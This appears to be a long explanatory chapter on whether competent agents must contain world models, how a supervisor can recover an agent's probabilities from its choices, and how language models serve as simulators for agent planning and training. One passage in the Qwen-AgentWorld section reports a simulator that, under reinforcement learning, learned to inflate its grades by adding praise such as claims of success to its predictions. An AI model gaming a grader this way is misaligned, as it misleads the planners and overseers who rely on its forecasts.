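If the agent verifies when V is 1,000, the supervisor learns only that P is above 0.002. The supervisor can narrow the range by asking about databases of many different values. If the agent deletes at once when the data is worth 20 but verifies when it is worth 21, P must lie between about 0.049 and 0.051. The supervisor can therefore estimate P from the agent's choices, even though the agent has not stated a probability and may have no component that stores one.

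Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition function of its environment, however it was built or trained. Their new procedure works out the world model from the agent's policy and goals. Planning instead works out a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from a world model and a policy.

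The good regulator theorem is a famous forerunner of this idea. Conant and Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem proves much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in a given state, and Conant and Ashby count this rule for choosing actions as the model. A controller that took the same action in every state would also count as having a model, even though its rule contains no information about the environment.

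### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Every state must be reachable from every other state through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

A goal is a sequence of steps. Each step specifies some states or actions and whether the agent must reach them now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions and results, or find an engineer and report the fault. A good robot picks whichever is more likely to work.

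The theorem compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent has failure rate d at depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

(agent's chance of success) ≥ (1 − d) × (best possible chance of success)

If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

This condition concerns results in the real environment, unlike older work on inferring beliefs from choices. Savage's representation theorem, for instance, shows that anyone who chooses consistently enough can be described as maximizing some utility under some beliefs. Those beliefs may be false, and one can fit beliefs even to an agent that chooses at random.

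### Reading a probability from a switch

Suppose the supervisor wants the probability P that the copying tool produces an incomplete copy, and the true value is 0.05. The agent can discard a copy and run the tool again as often as it likes. The procedure works as follows:

1. The supervisor fixes a number of attempts N, say 50, and a threshold k.
2. The supervisor gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. It can press button A and then run the tool 50 times with at most k incomplete copies, or press button B and then run the tool 50 times with more than k incomplete copies.
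3. The supervisor records which button the agent presses, which reveals the alternative it is pursuing.
4. The supervisor repeats this with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until the agent switches from B to A.
5. The estimate of P is the value of k at the switch, divided by N.

Once the agent has pressed a button, it cannot influence how many copies turn out incomplete. The chance of exactly r incomplete copies is therefore given by the binomial formula:

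Pr(r) = [N! / (r! (N − r)!)] × Pʳ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ

Adding up these chances for P = 0.05 and N = 50 gives the following:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.077 | 0.923 | B |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.721 | B |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.459 | A |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.240 | A |

The best possible agent switches at k = 2, so the estimate is 2/50 = 0.04. Such an agent always switches at the median of the distribution, which is within 1 of N × P, so the estimate is within 1/N of P.

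An imperfect agent makes the switch point less certain. At k = 2, button B's chance of success is 85% of button A's, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 may press either. At k = 3, it is only 32% of button A's, so the agent has to press A. The agent therefore switches at k = 2 or k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.04 or 0.06.

The supervisor needs only the agent's first action, so the agent never needs to run the copying tool. This makes the procedure quick and harmless, but it also means the supervisor accepts the agent's failure rate without checking it.

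### How large the error can be

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal (running the tool in the right state and getting the specified result), and pressing the button adds one more. So N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. In these terms, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

With P = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the limit is about 0.105 at depth 51 and 0.033 at depth 501. Depth matters more than reliability. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 at depth 501 has a limit of 0.045, lower than that of a nearly flawless agent at depth 51.

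The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01, d = 0.1 and n = 51, the limit on the error is 0.021, about twice the probability. Even a perfect agent would press button A from the start, because 25 attempts have a 78% chance of producing no such event, so its choices would give an estimate of zero. The limit would fall to 0.001 only if the agent were competent at goals about 22,000 steps deep. Richens and colleagues accept that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, need not learn every unlikely transition. This is a serious gap for a supervisor, since many of the worst accidents are rare.

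The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. The agent can redo a faulty copy, but it cannot recover lost data. If new databases keep arriving, the assumption still holds, because the agent moves on to the next job after a loss. The assumption fails when a loss ends the work altogether, such as the destruction of a company's only records, so the theorem does not show what a competent agent must know about such a loss.

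### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. A program that saw only their choices then estimated all the transition probabilities. Its mean errors included these:

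| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error up to a point, after which only more experience helped. The agents planned with a model learned from their random steps. The estimates presumably converged on that model, including its mistakes, and a model learned from 500 steps has many.

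Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, and at that rate the formula puts no limit on the error. Yet the mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became competent at deeper goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough to recover a world model in practice, at least in small environments. However, these agents had explicit world models, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure but not the claim that an agent built without a world model must have one anyway.

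The procedure can also show what an agent believes. If the supervisor assumes that the agent performs nearly optimally according to its own model, rather than in the real environment, the same steps recover that model with the same limit on the error. A supervisor who already has good data on copying failures might find this version more useful, since it would show where the agent is mistaken.

### Agents that pursue only immediate results

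The theorem holds only for goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that no similar guarantee is possible for agents that care only about the state immediately after their action. An optimal agent of this kind has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state, but not how likely that outcome is. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so the agent's choices would reveal nothing about them.

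Such an agent might still know the probabilities, but its success would not be evidence that it does. For example, an agent asked only to reach the state "copied, verified" at its next step can run the check every time without any estimate of how often copies fail.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see the state

Language-model agents usually sample their output at random and see only part of their environment, so they violate two of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

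For agents that choose at random, the supervisor looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to press A than B. This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that always tossed a coin between the buttons would achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes suggests this is expected because an agent can use randomness to get by with a shallower understanding of its task.

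The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and the agent never knows where it is. It holds because the test goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually take the right action in the right state, as many times as the goal requires. The agent needs knowledge only to choose which button to press at the start, and the right choice depends only on P. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without being aware of it. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell states apart could be optimal without knowing P. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

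This explanation shows a weakness in the original theorem. Being good at the test goals amounts to being good at betting on P, so assuming that the agent is competent already assumes much of the conclusion. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) make a similar criticism in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, where they accept the assumption as valid but find the class of goals unnatural.

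Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals allow every possible order of successes and failures, about 10¹⁵ orders for 50 attempts. The simpler goals offer a choice between two unbroken runs, such as one incomplete copy or s complete copies in a row. If the chance P of an incomplete copy is 0.05, the best agent prefers the run of complete copies up to s = 58, when the chance of that run is 0.0510, and switches at s = 59, when it is 0.0485. Solving P = (1 − P)ˢ at the midpoint, s = 58.5, gives P ≈ 0.050. The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

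### Competence that varies from place to place

The original theorem uses a single failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a demanding assumption for deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of achieving some goal, then on a longer goal that requires achieving the first one 100 times in a row, it has at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best possible chance. Errors compound as they do in LeCun's argument about long answers, so no imperfect agent of this kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed level at every depth.

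Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent's choices are consistent with a failure rate of d < 0.5 on the goals for a particular transition, they certify it, and the error in the recovered probability is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2d)) + d · P(1 − P) / (1 − 2d)

where N is again the number of attempts. With d = 0.1, the three guarantees compare as follows:

| Guarantee | P = 0.5, 25 attempts | P = 0.5, 250 attempts | P = 0.01, 25 attempts | P = 0.01, 250 attempts |
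|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| Cifuentes, agent may choose at random | 0.189 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.014 |
| Lu and colleagues, certified transition | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.004 |

Certification gives a much tighter limit for an even chance when the goals are fairly short. But the formula's second term does not shrink with more attempts, so the limit never falls below 0.031 for P = 0.5 and d = 0.1.

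To certify a transition, an auditor must already know its true probability or have a good estimate from a simulator or past records. The method therefore identifies where an agent's knowledge is sound, but it can't be used to find unknown probabilities. In one demonstration, Lu and colleagues placed objects in a maze with 625 states. The agent took a nearly optimal route to a key and a door at certified transitions, but it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. Like the agents in the 20-state test, it planned with a model learned from experience.

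They also prove that poor performance reveals little about an agent's beliefs. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as competent. An observer who sees only the behavior can't tell whether the agent has a false model or plans badly with an accurate one.

The taxi networks described earlier nearly always predicted a valid turn without having a coherent map. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to agents that are competent across a wide range of goals. The networks could not cope with detours, so they did not meet that condition.

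### What a single goal reveals

Most trained agents have a much narrower purpose than the theorem assumes. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer can learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for just one reward. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, the answer is exactly

|S| × log₂|A| bits

With 20 states and 5 actions, this is 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits.

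The proof uses symmetry. A deterministic policy without memory assigns one action to each state, so there are 5²⁰ possible policies, or about 10¹⁴. The observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely. Swapping the labels on the actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the environments. Ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰, which amounts to about 46 bits of information. The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes a discounted sum, a total over a fixed period (with minor conditions) or a long-run average.

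Forty-six bits is very little compared with a full description of this environment, which consists of 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy supplies about one fortieth of a bit for each. The database agent illustrates why a policy reveals so little. Its decision to verify when the data is worth 1,000 shows that P is above 0.002, which rules out some environments but still allows P to be anywhere between 0.002 and 1.

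The calculation covers only exactly optimal policies, and Harwood and colleagues have not yet extended it to nearly optimal ones. They also make no claim about what form the information takes inside an agent. Success at one task implies a few facts about the world, but implying a complete model, as in the earlier theorem, takes success at many different tasks. An agent trained for a single purpose can therefore be excellent at its job while knowing very little about what its other actions would do.

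### Does the theorem favor explicit models?

Engineers have used model-free training partly to avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. Richens and colleagues argue that this reason disappears if every general agent must learn one anyway, and that it then makes sense to build explicit models, which have other advantages such as planning and easier interpretation.

The theorem implies that the policy of a general agent it covers will contain the information in a world model, but not that an engineer has to design a component for that information, choose what the component should predict, or train it separately. Model-free training still avoids that work. One could even argue that if training on enough varied tasks produces the knowledge as a by-product, there is less reason to build a separate model to improve performance. A language model trained without an explicit world model could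 satisfy the theorem as well as MuZero could.

The case for explicit models has to rest on what people can do with them, and the theorem offers little help there. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could consist of an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal. It would meet all the theorem's conditions, and the supervisor could recover P from the entries for the two buttons, even though nothing in the agent would compute or consult P.

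The theorem also does not imply that the model inside the agent is separable or readable. The supervisor's recovered table is both, since the supervisor chose the states and can query the table at will. But the table is only a copy, so editing it would not affect the agent's behavior, whereas editing an explicit planner's table could change the planner's next decision. The copy could still be useful for forecasting, and Richens and colleagues suggest using recovered models in safety methods that require a world model.

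Unlike the probes described earlier, recovery from choices needs no access to the network's activations, so it could work on a model whose weights are secret. The same procedure also applies to any agent that meets the conditions. However, it can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent that understands the copying tool perfectly but plans badly may press the wrong button.

### What recovery would cost

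For each transition, the supervisor has to find the value of k at which the choice switches. Trying the values in order takes up to N queries. A binary search, which starts in the middle and halves the range each time, takes about log₂ N, or roughly 5 queries for 25 attempts and 8 for 250. The 20-state environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, so recovering them all takes about 10,000 queries with 25 attempts. The 625-state maze has nearly 2 million, which would take about 16 million queries with 250 attempts.

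These numbers grow quickly. A state made up of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to query an agent about. Office work has no agreed list of states at all. Complete recovery is therefore infeasible for the agents that people most want to supervise. None of these four papers reports an attempt at it on a large neural network, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

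Recovering one important probability is far more practical. A supervisor who cares about incomplete copies needs only a handful of queries, or somewhat more if the agent's answers vary at random. Language-model agents accept goals in English, so the supervisor could describe the two buttons in a prompt. It would be harder to know how far to trust the result. The limit on the error depends on how often the agent fails at such goals, and measuring that requires the true probabilities, which the supervisor doesn't have. The supervisor could estimate the failure rate on events whose probabilities are already known, such as failures of an older copying tool, but would then have to assume that the agent is equally competent with the new one.

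## Language models used as simulators

Office work has no agreed list of states, but a language model can describe the likely result of a command in ordinary words. Developers use the model as a world model by giving it the history and a proposed action and having it generate the environment's next response. A planner then compares the predicted responses and picks an action. The planner is often the same language model with a different prompt.

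For the database agent, a program might run the model three times. The first run lists candidate actions, such as deleting the original or counting the rows first. The second predicts what the server would show after each action. The third selects the action with the best predicted result, and the program executes it. A supervisor would then have a written prediction for every candidate before the program acted, which the plain language-model agent does not provide.

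### RAP and WebDreamer

An early version was RAP, short for "reasoning via planning", which Hao, Gu and colleagues described in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). In a puzzle about stacking blocks, RAP's state is an English description of which block sits on which. The language model proposes moves and, with another prompt, describes the arrangement that each move would produce. These descriptions become the nodes of a search tree. To decide which branch to extend, the search picks the action a with the highest value of

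Q(s, a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average reward so far after taking action a in state s, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited s, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and w sets how strongly it favors actions it has rarely tried. The rewards also come partly from the language model, for example from its estimate of whether a move helps. One network supplies the moves, the predicted states and much of the scoring, so an error in how it models the puzzle can distort all three.

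WebDreamer, from Gu, Zhang and colleagues' *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2025), uses a language model to simulate clicks on a web page. For each candidate click, the model describes the page that would probably follow and rates how much it would advance the task. The program then performs the best-rated click. WebDreamer looks only a short way ahead because a web page can contain almost anything, whereas stacked blocks follow exact rules, so a description of them can stay correct for many steps. Simulation avoids having to try actions on the live site and undo them, which matters because purchases cannot always be undone. But with four candidates, predicting and rating each result separately adds eight model runs to every click.

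### Models trained to simulate

RAP relied on a general-purpose model that nobody had trained to simulate. WebDreamer's developers also trained a small model, Dreamer-7B, specifically to predict web pages, and reported that it worked about as well as GPT-4o. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how much such training helps. They had GPT-4o act in four text environments and recorded what it did and what came back, including its failures. For a fifth, StableToolBench, they used a public dataset. They then trained small models to generate the environment's next response, along with a signal for whether the task had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the real response exactly:

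| Environment | Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | Science experiments | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0.0 | 48.9 |

The figures for TextWorld are too low, because several wordings can describe the same state. Even so, a trained model with 7 billion parameters beat a much more capable general model in every environment. The first three environments have fixed rules, which the model could learn from about 20,000 recorded episodes. WebShop needed about 70,000, and accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000 examples.

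To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues let seven agents play whole episodes inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. The average ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop, where the simulator had to generate search results itself. When the researchers started the WebShop rollouts from real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

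The simulator misled some agents much more than the average. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every TextWorld episode inside the simulator, but only 69% of its action sequences worked on replay. Weak agents try actions that GPT-4o never tried, and the simulator's training data contained few examples of the results. Training a SciWorld simulator on the same amount of data from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, although GPT-4o-mini was not among the four.

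*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, extends this approach to seven kinds of computer work: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, websites and desktop systems. The simulator represents screens as structured text instead of images. The developers collected more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained in three stages:

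1. In continued pretraining, the model learns from recorded interactions and from professional texts on subjects such as law and medicine. The loss skips most turns in which a tool merely echoes its input, since these reveal little about the environment.
2. In supervised training, it learns from 7,094 examples to reason about a command before predicting the response.
3. In reinforcement learning, a second language model grades each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. These grades carry 90% of the weight in the reward, and programs that check for correct answers carry the rest.

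In the third stage, the simulator learned to inflate its grades by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". This is troubling because a planner would treat such a line as a forecast of success. The automatic checks and stricter grading instructions reduced the problem.

The developers tested the result on 2,170 real interactions, with GPT-5.2 scoring each prediction against the true response from 0 to 100. The training evidently works, since it raised the average score of the larger of their two models from 54.7 to 58.7, but GPT-5.4, a good general model, was close behind at 58.3. No model scored above 38 on simulating web search, which depends on facts that change daily. Most encouragingly, reinforcement learning on terminal commands alone also improved predictions in other domains. It raised one model's terminal score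 from 32.8 to 47.0, its software engineering score from 52.0 to 63.5, and its search score from 20.2 to 32.0.

### Simulating while acting, and simulating to make training data

An agent can consult a simulator before each action, as WebDreamer does, or its developers can use the simulator beforehand to produce training material. The two uses differ in the accuracy they require and in what a supervisor can inspect.

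Li and colleagues tried the first use on WebShop's checkout, which ends the episode and cannot be undone. Before paying, the agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks per episode, all seven agents improved. The gain was 1 percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.3 for GPT-5 and 15.6 for GPT-4 Turbo. More checks did not reliably help, and with up to 50 the gain for GPT-5 shrank to half a point. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's context and moves its behavior away from what the simulator has learned. Long rollouts were least faithful in WebShop, so the improvement suggests that a simulator can help with one important step even when it is unreliable over many. Human overseers can also use this kind of check, as discussed later.

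A small agent trained on 1,000 successful SciWorld episodes generated by a language model simulator performed as well as one trained on 1,000 real episodes. Training on both sets together worked better than training on either alone.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* goes further and runs reinforcement learning inside the simulator. It generated 4,000 simulated environments for a general office agent from a small set of real recordings. An agent trained there improved from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of real tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. An agent trained with an ordinary language model as the simulator gained 1.3 points on the first and did not improve on the second.

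In some cases, the gains came mainly from changing the environment rather than imitating it faithfully. On one tool-use benchmark, an agent's score fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after training in the plain simulator. When the developers instructed the simulator to produce intermittent errors, incomplete results and batches that partly failed, the agent reached 36.1%. For search, they had the simulator invent self-consistent fictional worlds, such as one set in 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. An agent cannot answer questions about such a world from memory, so it has to learn to search. On real search tasks, this agent scored 50.3, compared with 45.6 for one trained against a live search engine over the same early period of training. The simulated results were designed to omit the full answer, and the agent learned to open more pages, while the one trained on the live engine learned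 to open fewer.

Like Dreamer 4, these agents use the simulator only during training. A supervisor could examine the simulated training experience, but would not find a prediction there for any particular decision the agents later make.

### Training foresight into the policy

Some developers train the policy itself to predict the results of actions instead of using a simulator. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) proposed letting an agent try actions and learn to predict their results before it learns which ones to choose. Li and colleagues similarly trained a model to predict the environment before training it to act there. After reinforcement learning, it had higher success rates in ALFWorld and SciWorld than a model without the prediction training.

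*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on single predictions only, with no tool calls and no tasks to complete. Surprisingly, the same model then did better as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33% to 40% on terminal tasks and from 42% to 47% on difficult programming tasks. It also improved on kinds of work that the prediction training had left out.

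In one terminal task, the agent had to route messages to a mailing list, but the mail server rejected the recipient as unknown. Before the training, the agent predicted that changing the routing table would be enough, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the routing table, so it edited the list of valid recipients instead. Across terminal tasks, the share of the agent's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This is consistent with better prediction leading to better action, but does not prove it. The comparison model had received no extra reinforcement learning, so practice at careful reasoning may account for some of the gain.

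*Internalizing the Future* reports an obstacle to this approach, which it calls the format-capability gap. A model that learns to write forecasts late in training may learn only their form. After ordinary training, a model with 2 billion parameters was taught to write a forecast before each action. Its forecasts looked right but were often wrong, and its average score on seven sets of questions that require searching fell from 38.2 to 37.4.

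Their solution was to start earlier. They took 200 billion tokens of recorded agent behavior and inserted, at random points, a summary of what happened later in the recording and an estimate of the chance of success. After a model had trained on this material, the same lesson in writing forecasts raised its score from 39.9 to 41.8. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward when events it had forecast took place, and a further reward for an honest estimate of its chances:

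reward = I − (q − I)²

I is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and q is the probability of success that the model outputs. If the true probability is 0.6, a model that outputs 0.6 receives an average reward of 0.36, while one that outputs 0.9 receives 0.27, so overconfidence lowers its reward.

The finished model scored 50.6, compared with 46.1 for ordinary training followed by reinforcement learning and 48.4 for a version based on early experience. On competition mathematics the three scores were close, at 29.5%, 28.0% and 28.6%. The model writes down a forecast and its confidence in it before acting, so a reader can inspect both. However, the scores measure only whether the answers improved, so they don't establish that each action followed from the forecast before it.

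### Nine models with a perfect simulator

Any test of a learned simulator mixes two questions: whether its predictions are good, and whether the agent makes good use of them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed the first by making the predictions perfect. They gave nine models that handle images and text four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding the way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each turn, an agent could act for real or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The researchers also ran the tasks without the copy, and again with instructions to simulate every action first:

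| Model | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with compulsory simulator | Episodes in which it used the optional simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | over 99% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
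| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a flawless simulator, and the two that improved gained at most 2 points, which is too little to mean much in a single run. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every episode, and its score fell the most. GPT-5 benefited in the two games where a mistake can be permanent, rising from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, though its average doesn't show this. Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45% on the frozen lake.

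To find out why, Qian and colleagues examined 60 episodes by hand and had GPT-4o classify the rest. GPT-4o's main diagnosis matched theirs in 82% of the cases they had checked. Simulation helped when it clarified the current state or exposed a flaw in a plan. When it hurt, the agent had often become stuck in a loop of simulating and replanning. Other agents misread the predicted result or lost track of the goal. Agents also tended to simulate a single favored action to confirm it, instead of comparing several. Qian and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a sound way to decide what to simulate, how to interpret the result and when to act on it.

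Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, but harder episodes probably prompted more simulation. The losses under compulsory use may partly reflect the limit of 15 turns per episode, because a simulation uses up a turn in the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe. GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 simulations per episode when it had to simulate, which would leave two or three turns for real moves. Running out of turns could explain much of its drop to 4%.

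It was hard to get the models to use the simulator. On the robot-arm task, a prompt that favored it raised GPT-4o's usage only from 12.9% to 13.7%. On a separate set of questions about images, where a video generator replaced the perfect copy, GPT-5 never used it. Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen model on 531 good examples increased its usage by about 13% and brought small gains on familiar tasks, so agents can learn the skill to some extent. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at this.

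The study tests whether a language model can manage a simulator without a fixed procedure. In MuZero, a fixed program determines when to simulate, how many branches to compare and how to use the results. RAP and WebDreamer also follow fixed procedures. The study's poor results therefore support putting the planning loop in a program outside the language model more than they count against planning with predictions in general.

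### Filtering and checking the predictions

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, in which an agent drafts an action, a simulator predicts the result, and the agent chooses again after seeing the prediction. One language model plays both roles, and its weights never change. The simulator improves because the program keeps a memory for it. Part of the memory stores past actions with their real results, and the program retrieves the five most similar cases for each new prediction. Another part stores written rules that the model derives from its own mistakes. The program hides a prediction from the agent if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the words in it is too low.

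The memory made the simulator far more accurate. With Gemma-4-26B, exact matches in ALFWorld rose from 4% to 53%. Task success, counted as at least one success in five attempts, improved much less. ReAct and ReflAct are two styles of prompting the agent:

| Environment and agent | Gemma-4-26B alone | With WorldEvolver | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With WorldEvolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
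| ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct | 44.4% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 42.2% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Gemma improved in all four settings, though its gains in ALFWorld were two or three tasks out of 134. GPT-5.4-mini improved in two and got worse in two, and its confidence intervals with and without WorldEvolver overlap throughout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already infer most results without the simulator. If they are right, the benefit of this kind of simulator may shrink as agents improve, at least in simple text worlds.

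In another test, prediction accuracy also fell much more than task success. When the researchers cleared the memory before each ScienceWorld episode, exact matches fell from 52% to 21%. When they cleared it before each task, success fell by only about 1 point. This drop was small partly because the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at a task. A wrong prediction also does no harm unless it changes the agent's action and the agent fails to recover. Lambert and colleagues also found only a weak link between accuracy and reward in planners for simulated machines.

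Hybrid-WM, the system in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, gives prediction to a separate small network trained on real transitions. For each available action, this network predicts the next state, the risk and the value, and the program passes the most promising and the riskiest actions to the language model. The language model picks one and states which parts of the task it expects to change. The program then compares the two forecasts:

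agreement = (items both expect to change) / (items either expects to change)

If the language model predicts that steps 1 and 2 of a job will change status and the network predicts steps 2 and 3, agreement is 1/3, because only one of the three steps is in both predictions. When agreement is low, the language model re-evaluates its forecast or its action.

With Hybrid-WM, a simulated language-model agent had a success rate of 83.8%, against 66.8% for one that only replans after each step. The simulation used a program that imitates how often GPT-4o-mini makes various errors, so that the experiment could be run on a large scale. GPT-4o-mini itself completed every task on the four benchmarks with or without Hybrid-WM, so those runs could not show an improvement. Other live runs give a better estimate of the gain, about 4 points instead of 17. The success rate rose from 75.5% to 79.5% on one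 of the benchmarks and from 83.3% to 87.2% on a different kind of task.

The live runs support the narrower claim that the agent's predicted states contained fewer mistaken beliefs. Their share fell from 17.6% to 3.5% on the four benchmarks, while token use rose by about 20%. Fewer mistakes could matter to a supervisor who relies on the agent's account of the current state, even when every task succeeds.

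### Predicting what follows and predicting what an action causes

The distinction that Alaswad and colleagues draw, between what accompanies an action and what the action causes, applies to simulators too. One that matches its training records perfectly can still mislead an agent. Suppose half of all database copies are small and fail 1% of the time, and half are large and fail 9% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5%. Experienced administrators know which is which. They delete the original without checking after 90% of small copies but only 10% of large ones. In their records, the share of unverified deletions that lost data is

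(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.09) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.018

A model trained on records that omit the size will predict a 1.8% risk. An agent that relies on this prediction and deletes after every copy will lose data 5% of the time.

Song and Cai (2027), who also developed Hybrid-WM, analyze how a simulator's predictions can be wrong when they rely on correlations rather than causes. Their paper, *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, considers agents that coordinate several services. Their example is a shop in which a payment update usually comes before a shipment. Suppose a fraud check triggers both. A simulator trained on the shop's logs would predict a shipment after any payment update, but if an agent marked an order as paid without the fraud check, nothing would ship.

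They prove that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Take the best possible predictor trained on passive records, and let it predict the results of deliberate actions. Even with unlimited data, its average squared error is at least

(true average result of the action − predicted result)²

averaged over situations. In the database example this is (0.05 − 0.018)², or about 0.001, on top of the error that chance makes unavoidable. When one service feeds another, the mistake travels along the connections, and it can grow, shrink or cancel out on the way.

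One remedy is to record the hidden factor, here the size of the copy. Another is to let the agent act and observe the results. Song and Cai propose a method that maps links between services by looking for cases where an action in one produces a response in another. They show that the number of trials needed for each link grows only with the logarithm of the number of links. If there are 10 real links, each action occurs in half of the trials, and each response is detected 80% of the time, about 14 trials per link give a 95% chance of finding all 10. This guarantee does not rule out false links. The method also treats the agent's ordinary actions as experiments, which is safe only if no hidden factor influenced them.

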